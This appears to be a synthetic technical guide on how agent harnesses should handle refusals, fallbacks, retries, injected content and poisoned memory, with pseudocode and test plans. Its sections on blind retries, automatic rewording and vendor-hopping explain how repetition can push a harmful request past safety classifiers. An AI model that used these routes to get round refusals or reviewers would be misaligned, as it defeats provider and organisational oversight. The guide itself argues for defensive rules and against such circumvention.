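3. **The fallback model answers.** The harness receives one ordinary response, which names the model that wrote it. A "fallback" block in the response also names the model that declined and the refusal category.
4. **Later calls stay with the fallback model.** For about an hour, the API sends the rest of the conversation straight to that model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing.

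Anthropic doesn't publish which fallback model the API chooses for each model, so a harness has to read it from the response. Anthropic says that in Claude's own apps, cybersecurity requests refused by Fable models go to Claude Opus 4.8, while refused requests about biology or AI development go to Claude Opus 5.

Developers can also name up to three fallback models, which the API tries in order. Each must be on the original model's list of permitted targets. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The fallback models have safeguards too, and if they all decline, the harness gets the last one's refusal.

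If a model refuses partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the partial text but doesn't receive any tool call the first model had already written. Anthropic tells developers to drop calls to their own tools from that part of the history. If the harness had already run a refund call, the fallback model would have no record of it and might request the refund again. A harness should therefore wait for the whole response before it runs any tool that changes something.

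### Why switching back can repeat the refusal

The log file stays in the history after the fallback model answers. If the harness returns to Fable for the next call, it resends the log file, and Fable's classifier will probably decline again.

Sticky routing avoids most of these predictable refusals. If a ticket takes 30 calls and the classifier declines the fourth, a harness with sticky routing normally gets one refusal, while a harness that tries Fable first on every call could get 27, each of which would count against Fable's rate limit.

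The API recognises the conversation by storing a hash (a short code computed from the text) of its beginning, along with the name of the model that answered. Anthropic calls the mechanism best-effort and warns that the API may try the original model again at any time. It will also do so if the customer replies the next day, because the record will have expired by then. The harness therefore has to include the fallback setting in every request.

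Switching models can also discard the agent's earlier reasoning. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can't read the reasoning that Fable 5.1 produced, so the API drops it. The fallback model receives a record of what the agent did in the first three calls, but not the reasoning behind it. One switch probably has a smaller effect than the Claude Code bug that cleared old reasoning on every turn, but the loss is a reason not to switch back and forth between models.

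### Server-side, SDK and hand-built fallback

In the setup above, the API handles the second attempt on the server. Anthropic also offers an SDK component that does this on the client, and developers can write their own logic.

| | Server-side | SDK component | Hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Claude API and some cloud services | Any platform that an Anthropic SDK supports | Anywhere |
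| Who picks the model | Anthropic, or the developer from the permitted list | The developer | The developer |
| What keeps later calls on the fallback model | A record on the server, for about an hour | A state object that the conversation's requests share | The harness |
| Who claims the fallback credit | The API | The SDK | The harness |

The fallback credit in the last row compensates for losing the prompt cache. Each model has its own cache, so the fallback model has to process the whole history again. At Claude Opus 5's price of $5 per million input tokens, a history of 200,000 tokens costs $1, compared with 10 cents if the model reads it from its cache. The credit covers this difference for the part that the first model had cached, so that part is billed as if the conversation had been on the second model from the start.

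To claim the credit, a hand-built fallback must return a token from the refusal within five minutes. The new request can use a different model, but its system prompt, history, tools and most of the optional headers that turn on test features must exactly match those of the refused request. Anthropic notes that the error for a header mismatch is easy to mistake for a problem with the request's content. If the API permanently rejects the token, the harness can retry without it at full price. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* likewise says that on Amazon's cloud service the credit saves money but the fallback works without it.

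However, if a tool on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, had already run before the refusal, a new request without the token runs it again and adds a second charge. Anthropic advises telling the caller about the cost or the error instead of retrying silently.

Fallback raises a different problem when measuring what models can do. Inspect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for running such tests, offers Anthropic's server-side fallback as an option. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a refused task without a fallback typically scores zero, the same as a task the model couldn't do. With a fallback, the score may be higher, but it reflects the work of two models. Inspect therefore records which model produced each response and counts the fallbacks in each task. Researchers who want to measure a single model can instead set Inspect to report an error at the first refusal.

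Inspect's fallback works only on Anthropic's own API. Its documentation lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted target for Fable 5, but Anthropic now lists Opus 5 as well. Such lists change, so a harness should read the current one from the API.

### Requests that miss the fallback

A developer may turn on the fallback for the main loop and assume that it covers the whole agent. Anthropic warns about several ways for requests to escape it:

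- **Subagents.** The setting doesn't carry over to model calls that a tool makes. If the support agent gives the log file to a subagent for a summary, the subagent's call is the first to contain the suspicious text, and it has no fallback unless the developer adds one.
- **Error handlers.** Suppose a call fails because of an overload and a separate function resends it without the setting. The overload may have passed, but now a refusal has nowhere to go. This can happen even in a conversation that has already moved to another model, because sticky routing applies only to requests that include the setting.
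- **Shared flags.** One part of the program may switch off a global fallback flag while another still relies on it. Anthropic recommends attaching the setting to each request.
- **Batches.** Server-side fallback doesn't work for batches. An item that includes the setting returns an error, so the harness has to collect the refused items and send them to another model separately.

If a harness allows only one fallback per user turn, a subagent can use it up before the main agent needs it. Anthropic advises counting attempts separately for each request.

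### When refusals exceed fallback capacity

A fallback also needs a model with capacity for the extra calls. If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached the rate limit for it, the API doesn't try it and returns the original refusal. The harness then receives a refusal even though the immediate problem is capacity.

Suppose a company starts 20 support tickets a minute and each takes 30 calls to Fable, for a total of 600 calls a minute. Its rate limit on the fallback model is 100 calls a minute. On a normal day, 5% of tickets trigger the classifier at the fourth call. That is one refusal a minute, and sticky routing sends the refused call and the ticket's remaining 26 calls to the fallback model.

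Then malware spreads among the company's customers, and many of them attach log files. The share of refused tickets rises to 25%.

| | Normal day | During the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets refused per minute | 1 | 5 |
| Calls to the fallback model per minute | 27 | 135 |
| Fallback limit per minute | 100 | 100 |
| Calls over the limit per minute | 0 | 35 |

The limit now has room for at most 3.7 of the five tickets, and fewer will finish because tickets that fail halfway have already used some of the capacity. Comparing five refusals a minute with a limit of 100 calls would not reveal this problem. Anthropic tells developers to size the limit for the refusals they expect, but with sticky routing they also have to count the calls that follow each refusal.

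When the API has skipped the fallback for lack of capacity, sending the request through Fable again doesn't help much. No fallback model has answered, so the API has no sticky record, and each new attempt goes to Fable first and uses some of its rate limit. It's better to wait, as the harness would after a rate limit, and then send the request directly to the model named in the refusal's "recommended_model" field. If sticky routing sends a call straight to the fallback model, the API has no earlier refusal to return and may return an ordinary rate-limit error instead, so the harness should handle that too.

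### The case for fallback

Classifiers flag a lot of harmless work. Anthropic calls the safeguards on its Fable models intentionally broad and tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, even though the models can help with routine tasks. It doesn't recommend Fable models for professional biology research, because the classifiers block a large fraction of the questions that could serve both good and harmful ends. A researcher using OpenAI's Codex reports similar trouble in the forum thread *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, describing blocked work and an access programme that seemed to be open only in the United States. This is a single complaint, but it shows how a false positive can block the work of someone who has no alternative.

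There is also a safety argument for fallback. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and policy area, according to what the model can do. Fable can therefore refuse a request because it is capable of causing harm in that area, even though the subject isn't banned. If a weaker model could add little to an attacker's abilities, letting it read the customer's log file carries less risk, and the customer still gets an answer.

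This argument depends on the provider's judgement of the weaker model. Customers can't easily check that judgement, since Anthropic says false positives are low in three of its categories but gives no rates. The argument also doesn't apply to a model the provider hasn't assessed for the purpose.

### Why blind retries weaken a safeguard

The case against treating refusals like errors starts with a simple calculation. Suppose a request really is harmful and each attempt has an independent chance p of slipping past the safeguard. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

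1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a safeguard has a 2% chance of failing on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails at least once is 20% over 11 attempts and 64% over 50. Claude Code allows 11 attempts for an overload. A harness that applied the same limit to refusals would make the safeguard about ten times as likely to fail, even if nobody meant to attack it.

The attempts are rarely fully independent. If a classifier always returns the same result for the same input, resending an unchanged request leaves the chance at p. If a safeguard checks the answer instead, the text may differ between attempts, but every attempt still responds to the same request.

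An average refusal rate doesn't show whether repeating a refused request will eventually get it through. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests in tests designed to get past its cybersecurity safeguards. The other 8.5% might be requests that always get through, in which case repeating a refused one changes nothing. Or every request might have an 8.5% chance on each attempt, so that at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report results for repeated attempts, and the truth is probably somewhere between the two.

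Treating a refusal as badly formatted output is dangerous because automatic rewording makes the attempts less alike. A harness that rewrites the request until it gets an answer is searching for a version that the safeguard fails to recognise. If it also uses each refusal to choose the next version, p may rise from one attempt to the next, and the formula will give too low a result. The harness runs the same search on harmful requests, even if the developer only wanted to rescue harmless ones.

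The formula can also give too high a figure, because providers respond to repetition. OpenAI says that an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels with GPT-5 first gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. All its later requests to that model then fail, including legitimate ones.

In UK AISI's Inspect, the built-in agent deepagent() retries a refusal up to three times by default, while another, react(), doesn't retry refusals unless the researcher asks for it. The extra attempts may be useful when testing a model's abilities, but a company that copied deepagent() into a live service would inherit that default and make up to four attempts at every refused step.

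In one of OpenAI's evaluations, an automated reviewer denies an action that the agent wanted to take. The agent may stop or look for a safer alternative, but it fails if it tries a similar command again or exploits a weakness to get around the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to circumvent the reviewer. A harness that resends denied requests would reintroduce the behaviour that OpenAI trains its models to avoid.

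### Where Anthropic draws the line

Anthropic uses prices, routing and fixed rules to separate a useful fallback from an attempt to get around a safeguard.

Charging for refusals makes repeated attempts to get past safeguards more expensive. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging on its own API for refusals that arrive before any output. On September 24, it began charging again, on every platform, for refusals related to biology, the development of competing AI models and the extraction of a model's reasoning. Anthropic says the purpose is to disrupt "attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request of 50,000 tokens costs 50 cents without caching. A single mistaken refusal is therefore a minor expense, but a thousand attempts would cost $500, whether they came from an attacker or from a harness stuck in a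 retry loop.

Cybersecurity requests refused before any output remain free, even though they too could come from an attacker. This avoids billing many defenders for the classifier's mistakes, but it also means there is no charge to deter attackers in that area.

Anthropic doesn't recommend a fallback model for requests to extract a model's reasoning. It advises developers to change the prompt, for instance by asking for a short explanation of the answer, and to contact support if the new version still fails. The restriction protects the model's reasoning from copying, so sending the request to a less capable model wouldn't address the concern.

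The firmest rule is that a request denied under an organisation's own policy should not go to another model. If a bank forbids employees to send account numbers to any model, for example, a fallback would repeat the violation. Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can enforce such policies with inference hooks, which let a company's own security server allow or deny each prompt before the model sees it. The feature was in beta from August 5 to October 20, 2026. Before version 2.1.239, Claude Code could respond to a denial by resending the request without streaming or by sending it to a fallback model, but Anthropic has since stopped this.

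Claude Code makes one exception to the rule against resending blocked content. If the API's output filter stops a stream before the model has finished its reasoning or started its answer, Claude Code sends the request once more. The second answer may be acceptable. If the filter stops that one too, the user sees an error.

### What OpenAI and Google do

OpenAI's guidance for its API describes no automatic fallback after a safety block. In mid-2026, an OpenAI help page described an option for Codex users to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model, while an additional safety check was running. OpenAI said the control wouldn't switch models silently and that using a different model didn't bypass its policies. A later version of the page doesn't mention the option. OpenAI now suggests narrowing a permitted request to a defensive purpose, but adds that rewording a request doesn't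 change whether it's allowed.

The procedure also depends on whether a person is present. OpenAI's monitor can pause a task if it flags a possible unauthorised action by Astra. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may then be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. A harness that automatically restarted the task would skip the review the pause was meant to allow.

Approved customers can get fewer refusals through Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that some models need a higher level of approval than others, and that after approval an owner of the API organisation has to enable access for a particular project. Owning the project isn't enough. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also requires users to stay within the project's approved scope. The programme gives a security team a legitimate way to reduce mistaken refusals without trying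 one model after another.

Google gives developers more control over its filters, letting them adjust or turn off those for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past the filters). These filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5, but Google always blocks some core harms, such as content that endangers children. The error message for a blocked request includes advice to modify the input and retry, and the guide doesn't mention a fallback model. A person can follow that advice sensibly, but a harness that follows it in a loop is carrying out the search described above.

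Google's *Model routing* explains that Gemini CLI, its coding agent, can automatically switch models after a server error or when a quota runs out, though by default it asks the user first. For advanced security work, Google has instead restricted a separate model to selected partners, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

### Who may authorise a fallback?

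A provider approves a fallback by permitting a particular model to take over after a particular kind of refusal. In any other fallback, the harness switches models without the provider's approval. If Claude refuses a request and the harness sends it to another company's model, Anthropic hasn't judged whether that model can answer safely, and the other company doesn't know that Claude refused.

A harness can also improvise a fallback among one company's models. Anthropic's server-side fallback doesn't cover refusals that Claude writes as ordinary text. If a harness detects such a refusal and tries other models until one complies, it has overridden the refusal without the provider's approval.

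Adding vendors can make the combined safeguard weaker than any single one. Suppose three models would wrongly answer a certain harmful request with chances of 5%, 10% and 20%. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one answers is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 31.6%

The models' mistakes may well overlap, since companies train on similar examples. If so, the chance that at least one model wrongly accepts the request is lower than if the mistakes were independent, but it can't fall below 20%, the rate of the most permissive model. The same calculation applies to an approved list of fallbacks, but there the provider has set each model's safeguards with that model's abilities in mind.

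A hospital or security firm may have good reasons to use another vendor's model that refuses less of its legitimate work, and that vendor applies its own policy. The company should make that choice in advance, for a defined kind of task, rather than let a program switch vendors in response to a refusal. It also has to decide whether the second vendor may receive the data, which in the support case might include names, addresses and passwords from the customer's log file.

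The table shows who can change the outcome for different refusals.

| What stopped the request | May the harness try another model? | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic classifier, with a recommended fallback | Yes, a permitted one | The developer, by turning on the fallback |
| Anthropic classifier for reasoning extraction | No | The developer, by fixing the prompt, or Anthropic's support |
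| The organisation's own policy check | No | The organisation's administrators |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards | Not automatically | OpenAI, through an appeal or its access programme |
| Google's adjustable filters | Not automatically | The developer, by changing the setting |
| Google's protections against core harms | No | Nobody on the customer's side |

The agent shouldn't be able to authorise a fallback, because its context may include injected content, such as an instruction in a support ticket to use a more permissive model. The list of allowed models therefore belongs in the harness's settings, where text from a ticket can't change it.

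## What retry rules follow for an agent harness?

A harness needs rules that distinguish between causes of failure and limit what it tries for each. The table shows which rules have experimental support and which follow from how model calls and stored state work.

| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Classify each failure before retrying | Measured for faulty tools, argued for refusals |
| Repeat a request unchanged only if the cause may have passed | Argument |
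| Count the retries of all layers against one budget | The problem is measured, the remedy mostly argued |
| Match each circuit breaker's scope to the cause | Argument |
| Treat a refusal as final for that model unless an authorised fallback exists | Anthropic's guidance and argument |
| Keep failed runs from writing to memory | Measured for mistaken lessons, argued for refusals |
| Try resets in order of reach, once each | Argument |

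### Classify before retrying

A harness that retries every failure the same way wastes attempts on requests that can't succeed. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tests whether it helps to diagnose the cause first. Its orchestrator, a program that does the job of a harness, infers the likely cause of a failure, picks a matching response within a budget, and checks the result. For example, it waits and retries after a timeout, repairs malformed arguments, and repeats a search that returned outdated information.

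The main experiment used 100 artificial tasks and simulated tools such as an order lookup and a shipping calculator. The researchers injected seven kinds of fault: timeouts, unavailable tools, malformed outputs, changed data formats, partial responses, outdated information and contradictory evidence. They compared five strategies at six fault rates, from zero to 50% per tool step, over 9,000 runs. The self-healing program completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for plain retries, 93.8% for replanning from scratch and 70.1% for a fixed workflow with no recovery.

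A separate experiment gave three of the strategies the same number of recovery attempts:

| Recovery attempts allowed | Self-healing | Replanning from scratch | Plain retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The lead over plain retries shrinks from 8.7 percentage points with one attempt to 0.8 with five, so diagnosis is most useful under a strict retry budget. In another test, removing the diagnosis step lowered the success rate from 99.3% to 95.7%. Removing the matched responses instead gave identical figures on every reported measure, so the test can't show how much each contributes.

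These results probably overstate the benefit in a real agent. The researchers wrote both the tasks and the recovery rules, and the main experiment simulated both the model's behaviour and the tools. The paper describes the faults as matched across strategies, but the seed that determined each fault depended on the strategy, so two strategies may have faced different faults on the same task. In a small test with a live model, plain retries, replanning and self-healing all completed every task.

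The study did not test refusals, injected content or poisoned state. The closest case to poisoned state was outdated information, which a new search repaired. Poisoned text, however, returns whenever the harness loads it. Another experiment replaced correct tool outputs with plausible wrong ones. Checking the answers reduced undetected errors from 17.6% to zero, but the checker used the benchmark's own success criteria, which a harness doesn't have for real tasks.

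Classification also adds code that developers have to maintain as providers change their signals. On one of its routes, the harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* misreported a refusal as an empty response and asked the model again.

### Repeat a request only if the cause may have passed

A harness can wait out an overload, but waiting doesn't change a ticket that triggers a classifier. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test suite for agents, likewise marks timeouts, dropped connections and temporary rate limits as recoverable by retrying, but not a rate limit caused by a suspended account.

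A retry could duplicate an action even after the cause of the failure has passed, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also warns. For example, a payment that timed out may be unsafe to resend.

Under this rule, the harness will sometimes give up on a request that would have worked on a retry. For instance, a model refusal might not recur if the model samples a different answer. Retrying once after an unfamiliar error is a reasonable compromise if the retry can't duplicate an action.

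### Use one budget for all layers

Retries multiply when a harness, an SDK and a gateway each have their own retry limit. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* measured this in its author's program, with a relay that answered every request with an overload error. The request layer tried three times in each of six rounds, so the harness sent 18 requests in about 260 seconds. The screen never showed more than "try 2 of 10", and the program's log recorded "after 3 attempts". The stop time on the screen was also five to six minutes later than the real one.

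The simplest fix is to turn off retries in the SDK and the gateway and let only the harness retry. If that isn't possible, the harness can send the number of attempts left and a deadline with each request. Resets and fallbacks should count toward the same limits, because each one also sends another model request.

A harness can set a small retry limit for each request, as Anthropic recommends, within a larger cap for the run, so that a subagent can't use up every attempt. A retry counter shared across runs then limits the load during an outage, as AWS recommends.

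When runs share a retry budget, one faulty run can use it up, and a healthy run may then fail because of a brief network fault that a single retry would have fixed. The cap on retries per run reduces this risk.

### Match each breaker to its cause

A circuit breaker's scope determines how much healthy work it stops along with the failing calls. A harness needs three scopes:

- **Provider faults, per model.** Anthropic's error guide for Claude Code says that capacity is tracked per model and suggests switching models during an overload. A breaker for the whole provider would also block models that still have capacity.
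- **Refusals, per session.** If one customer's log file triggers a classifier, the breaker should stop that session and leave the others running.
- **Suspect text, per source.** A source can be a ticket, a document or a memory entry. Once its breaker opens, no run should load that source until a person has reviewed it.

It is often unclear which text caused a refusal. The harness can start by looking for the cause in the text added to the context since the last successful call, because the model accepted everything before that. This may miss part of the cause if an earlier passage triggers the classifier only in combination with a new one.

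Narrow circuit breakers can miss a widespread problem, such as a changed classifier that refuses one call in each of many sessions. The harness should also alert an engineer when refusals rise across sessions, without blocking healthy sessions.

An attacker could also exploit a source breaker by adding text that makes the agent ignore an important ticket. Blocked tickets therefore have to go into a queue that somebody checks.

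### Treat a refusal as final for that model

Anthropic warns that repeating a refused request rarely works, and doing so can also weaken a safeguard. The harness should therefore not resend the request to the same model, and should use another model only if the provider or the organisation has authorised that fallback.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, ends an attempt at the first refusal that the agent's continuation check detects. The researchers count refusals separately but still score a refused attempt on what the agent had produced by then. They detect most refusals by matching phrases, so a harness that copied this rule could also stop after a normal answer that contained an apology.

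A refusal doesn't have to end the run. The harness can remove a suspect ticket and continue with the others, because the model no longer has to process the refused text. But it must not keep rewording the user's request until the model accepts it. If the user's own request caused the refusal, the harness should stop and pass the request to a person.

The drawback mainly affects legitimate users whose work triggers a classifier. Without an authorised fallback, they have to wait for a person to help.

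### Keep failed runs from writing to memory

A failed run can leave an agent with a wrong rule that affects later runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent follows the rule, the harness records what the agent did, and the agent later derives the same rule from that record. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove the records it influenced.

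Wang and colleagues compared ways to store experience, using three models and three sets of tasks. Storing only raw records led to higher success rates than storing only lessons in seven of the nine combinations of model and task set. Their own design keeps the records, writes new guidance for each task and discards that guidance afterwards. In seven of the nine combinations, this design had the highest success rate of the eight methods tested.

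This supports discarding lessons, but not all records of failure, because the design also includes learning from failed runs. A raw record is more dangerous after a refusal, since it may contain the text that caused it. The harness should keep that record in a log that agents don't load, and leave them at most a short note such as "Ticket 311 set aside after a refusal".

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) gives evidence for storing runs selectively. When agents stored every run, errors in memory made them fall further behind agents with error-free records. Agents with strict selection at first did worse than a comparison agent with a fixed memory of correct examples, but overtook it after about 2,000 runs. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) cites a gain of 10 percentage points from selective storage and deletion over letting memory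 grow unchecked.

A harness can hold new notes in a temporary area during a run and save them only if the run succeeds. It should leave out notes that came from a blocked source. As a result, the agent may have to relearn some useful facts.

### The decision table

The table combines these rules. Before any repeat, the harness has to check whether the failed step already changed something.

| Cause | First response | If the failure continues | Breaker scope |
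|---|---|---|---|
| Transient error | Wait, then resend the same request within the budget | Pause the run and resume it later | Model |
| Refusal | Use an authorised fallback if there is one | Remove suspect text by a reset, then ask a person | Session |
| Injected content | Stop tool calls and block the source | Return to a point before the text and have a person check the agent's actions | Source |
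| Poisoned state | Load a state without the suspect text | Have a person find the remaining copies | Source and its stored copies |
| Unknown | Resend once if this can't repeat an action | Ask a person | Session |

The harness should skip recovery attempts for some known errors, such as an invalid password or an empty account, and report them straight to the person who can fix them.

The following pseudocode shows the order of the decisions:

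```python
def handle_failure(run, request, failure):
    log.write(run, request, failure)       # outside the context

    if action_may_have_happened(run):
        return check_before_repeating(run)

    cause = classify(failure, run)

    if cause == TRANSIENT:
        if breaker[request.model].allows_call() and budget.take(run):
            return wait_and_resend(request)
        return pause_until_later(run)

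    if cause == UNKNOWN:
        if run.first_unknown_failure and budget.take(run):
            return wait_and_resend(request)
        return hand_to_person(run)

    if cause == REFUSAL:
        model = next_authorised_fallback(request, failure)
        if model and budget.take(run):
            return resend(request, model)
        if user_request_caused_it(run):
            return hand_to_person(run)

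    text = find_suspect_text(run)
    block_sources(text)

    for reset in [drop_last_turn, restore_checkpoint,
                  new_session_without_memory]:
        if reset.can_remove(text) and reset not in run.resets_tried:
            if budget.take(run):
                run.resets_tried.add(reset)
                return reset.apply(run)

    return hand_to_person(run)

def finish(run):
    if run.succeeded:
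        memory.save(run.notes, exclude=run.blocked_sources)
```

The classifier needs the run's history as well as the latest response. For instance, a refusal on the first call of a resumed session suggests poisoned state, while the same refusal just after the agent opens a new ticket suggests that the ticket triggered it.

### Resets in order of reach

When suspect text has to leave the context, the harness should begin with the reset that removes the least:

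1. **Drop the last turn.** If the text arrived in the latest tool result, the harness replaces that result with a short note. The note matters because each tool call in the history needs a result.
2. **Return to an earlier checkpoint.** The harness restores the conversation from before the text arrived. This also removes replies and summaries that the text influenced later.
3. **Start a new session without memory.** The harness loads the standing instructions from their original files, but no earlier conversation or saved notes.
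4. **Hand the task to a person.** The person gets the log, the suspect text and a list of completed actions.

The harness should try each automatic reset at most once for the same failure, because repeating it would remove the same text and probably produce the same result. It can also skip any reset that wouldn't remove the text that caused the failure. For example, if a saved note makes the first call of a new session fail, dropping the last turn won't help. None of the studies compares different orders of resets, so the case for trying smaller resets first rests on the argument that they lose less.

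The second reset needs a checkpoint at the right place. Anthropic says Claude Code creates one at every user prompt. An unattended agent that receives a single prompt and then reads ten tickets would therefore have only one, from before the first ticket. Its harness should save another before the agent opens each ticket.

The harness also has to restore the right state. Anthropic notes that the function for rewinding files in its developer kit leaves the conversation unchanged. Suspect text would therefore remain in the context. Claude Code's rewind menu can restore the conversation, the files or both. Restoring the files doesn't undo changes made by shell commands and usually doesn't undo those made by subagents.

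Public reports suggest that checkpoints often fail to repair a run completely. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 reports of recovery mechanisms used in real agent runs, and only 19 described a full recovery. Resuming from a checkpoint fully recovered the run in 1 of 27 reports, and undoing the agent's changes did so in 1 of 15. Most of the evidence came from bug reports, which people usually write when something has gone wrong, so these figures are not failure rates. But they are a reason to test resets and to involve a person after a few attempts.

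### What a reset can lose

A reset can remove instructions along with the suspect text. Suppose a user says halfway through a session, "Don't contact this customer by phone." If the harness returns to an earlier checkpoint, the agent may lose that instruction. The harness should therefore copy the user's messages from the log into the restored session, except any that caused the failure.

Some instructions are easy to miss because the harness doesn't store them as ordinary messages. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a program that stored a user's choice between two buttons as a tool result, then dropped the choice when it summarised the conversation. The program also replaced attachments with the word "[image]", which could remove evidence the agent needed.

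An agent that loses the evidence of a failed action can end up repeating it. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that rewrote their memory at each step with agents that only added to it. When agents rewrote their memory, feedback about an error remained after two steps in 25.6% of runs and after five steps in 0.8%. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for the agents that only added to memory.

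Restoring a checkpoint can also create a state that never existed. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that removes malware from a project and then scans it. If the harness restores the old files but keeps the clean scan result, the agent may release the infected project as safe. Similarly, an approval for one payment could authorise a second one after a rollback. After any reset, the harness should repeat safety checks on restored files and treat used approvals as expired.

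The log must stay outside the context because a reset would otherwise delete it, and because an agent that read the full log could bring the suspect text back. The harness can instead start the next attempt with a short note that lists the actions already completed and the sources the agent must not open.

The harness also has to write log entries early enough that they survive a crash. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends recording any call that could change something before the tool starts. If the program then crashes, the log shows that the action may have happened. In the reports that Hapuarachchi collected, logs performed better than any other mechanism. They led to a full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and never failed outright, because people used them to find and repair the problem.

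Logs may contain customer data and harmful text, so the company has to limit who can read them and keep them out of the agent's search and memory systems.

### A nightly agent with one poisoned ticket

Suppose an agent handles ten support tickets every night and makes four model calls per ticket, for a total of 40. Each attempt has an independent 2% chance of a transient error. Without retries, the chance that a run finishes is:

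0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%

With up to three attempts per call, a call fails only if all three attempts do, which has a probability of 0.02³, or 0.0008%. The chance that a run finishes is then:

(1 − 0.02³)⁴⁰ ≈ 99.97%

Retries are very effective here and add less than one call to an average run. With a cap of four retries per run, about 99.8% of runs would still finish.

The result assumes that errors are independent. If the provider were instead down all night on one night in 50, 98% of runs would finish without retries, and three quick attempts wouldn't complete the others. The harness would have to pause those runs and resume them later.

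Now suppose the fourth ticket on the first night contains a log file that always triggers the model's classifier. Ten new tickets arrive each day, and the agent starts with the oldest open one. No fallback is authorised. For simplicity, the table leaves out the rare runs that fail because of transient errors.

| Night | Tickets finished with uniform retries | Tickets finished with the rules above |
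|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10, and one goes to a person |
| Second | 0 | 10 |
| Third | 0 | 10 |
| Fourth | 0 | 10 |
| Fifth | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **3 of 50** | **49 of 50** |

With uniform retries, the agent finishes three tickets and opens the fourth. The harness sends the next call three times, gets three refusals and ends the run. On the second night it resumes the saved session, so the first call already contains the log file and is refused. Starting a new session each night wouldn't help, because the fourth ticket is now the oldest in the queue and the agent opens it first. Raising the limit from three attempts to 11 would only increase refusals over the five nights from 15 to 55.

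Under the rules, the harness doesn't resend the refused call. It blocks the fourth ticket, replaces the ticket's text in the context with a note, and lets the agent continue with the fifth. The fourth ticket goes to a person, and nothing from it enters the agent's memory. There is one refusal in five nights. An authorised fallback might let the agent finish the fourth ticket too.

Setting the log file aside helps because it keeps one failure from stopping unrelated work. If all ten tickets concerned the same break-in and the agent needed the file to answer any of them, it would have little left to do, and the whole task would have to go to a person.

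### How to test the rules

Developers can test these rules with a scripted provider, a small program that replaces the model's API and returns preset responses. It can refuse every request that contains a harmless marker such as "TEST-BLOCK-7", so developers can test refusals without sending harmful text to a real model.

| Cause | What to inject | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| Transient error | Two overload errors followed by a success, then a separate run with errors on every attempt | Finish the first run, and stop the second within the shared budget |
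| Refusal | A refusal with status 200 whenever the marker is present | Send the request to that model only once, use only an authorised fallback, and leave other sessions running |
| Injected content | A document that tells the agent to call a harmless test tool | Don't run the tool, block the document, and save none of its text in memory |
| Poisoned state | The marker in the session history, a summary and a saved note | Finish a later run without loading the marker, and keep the user's instructions |
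| Unknown | An unfamiliar error code | Resend at most once, then ask a person |

The scripted provider should count requests itself, because the harness's own log can be wrong, as it was in the overload test above.

Tests for refusals and poisoned state also need faults that persist. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injects each fault only once, and later calls work normally. That is useful for testing recovery from a brief problem, but a harness that retries every failure the same way would pass such a refusal test on its second attempt. A test must also record whether its fault occurred. In the same study, two faults that depended on the agent calling a particular tool occurred in only 71% and 74% of trials.

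The test should compare the final answer and any changed data with a known correct result, rather than pass every run that finishes, because agents sometimes invent an answer when a tool fails. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents on 30 tasks with faults that could persist. The agents recovered correctly 19% to 68% of the time, and 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication.

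For tools, developers can also start from a real failure. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records an agent's run and replays it with one of 12 kinds of fault. The developer then turns on a possible fix and repeats the run with the same fault. A team could compare a new retry rule with the old one this way.

For memory, Ding and colleagues recommend injecting bad entries and measuring how often recovery succeeds, how much state it loses and what it costs. All three are necessary because a harness could remove every bad entry by deleting the whole memory.

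The tests can be faulty, so *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests planting small mistakes in a copy of the program, such as a retry limit that is one too high, and checking that a test fails. Developers should also repeat the tests after changing the model, even to a larger one. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), the larger of two models lost at least as large a share of its normal score as the smaller one when tools failed.
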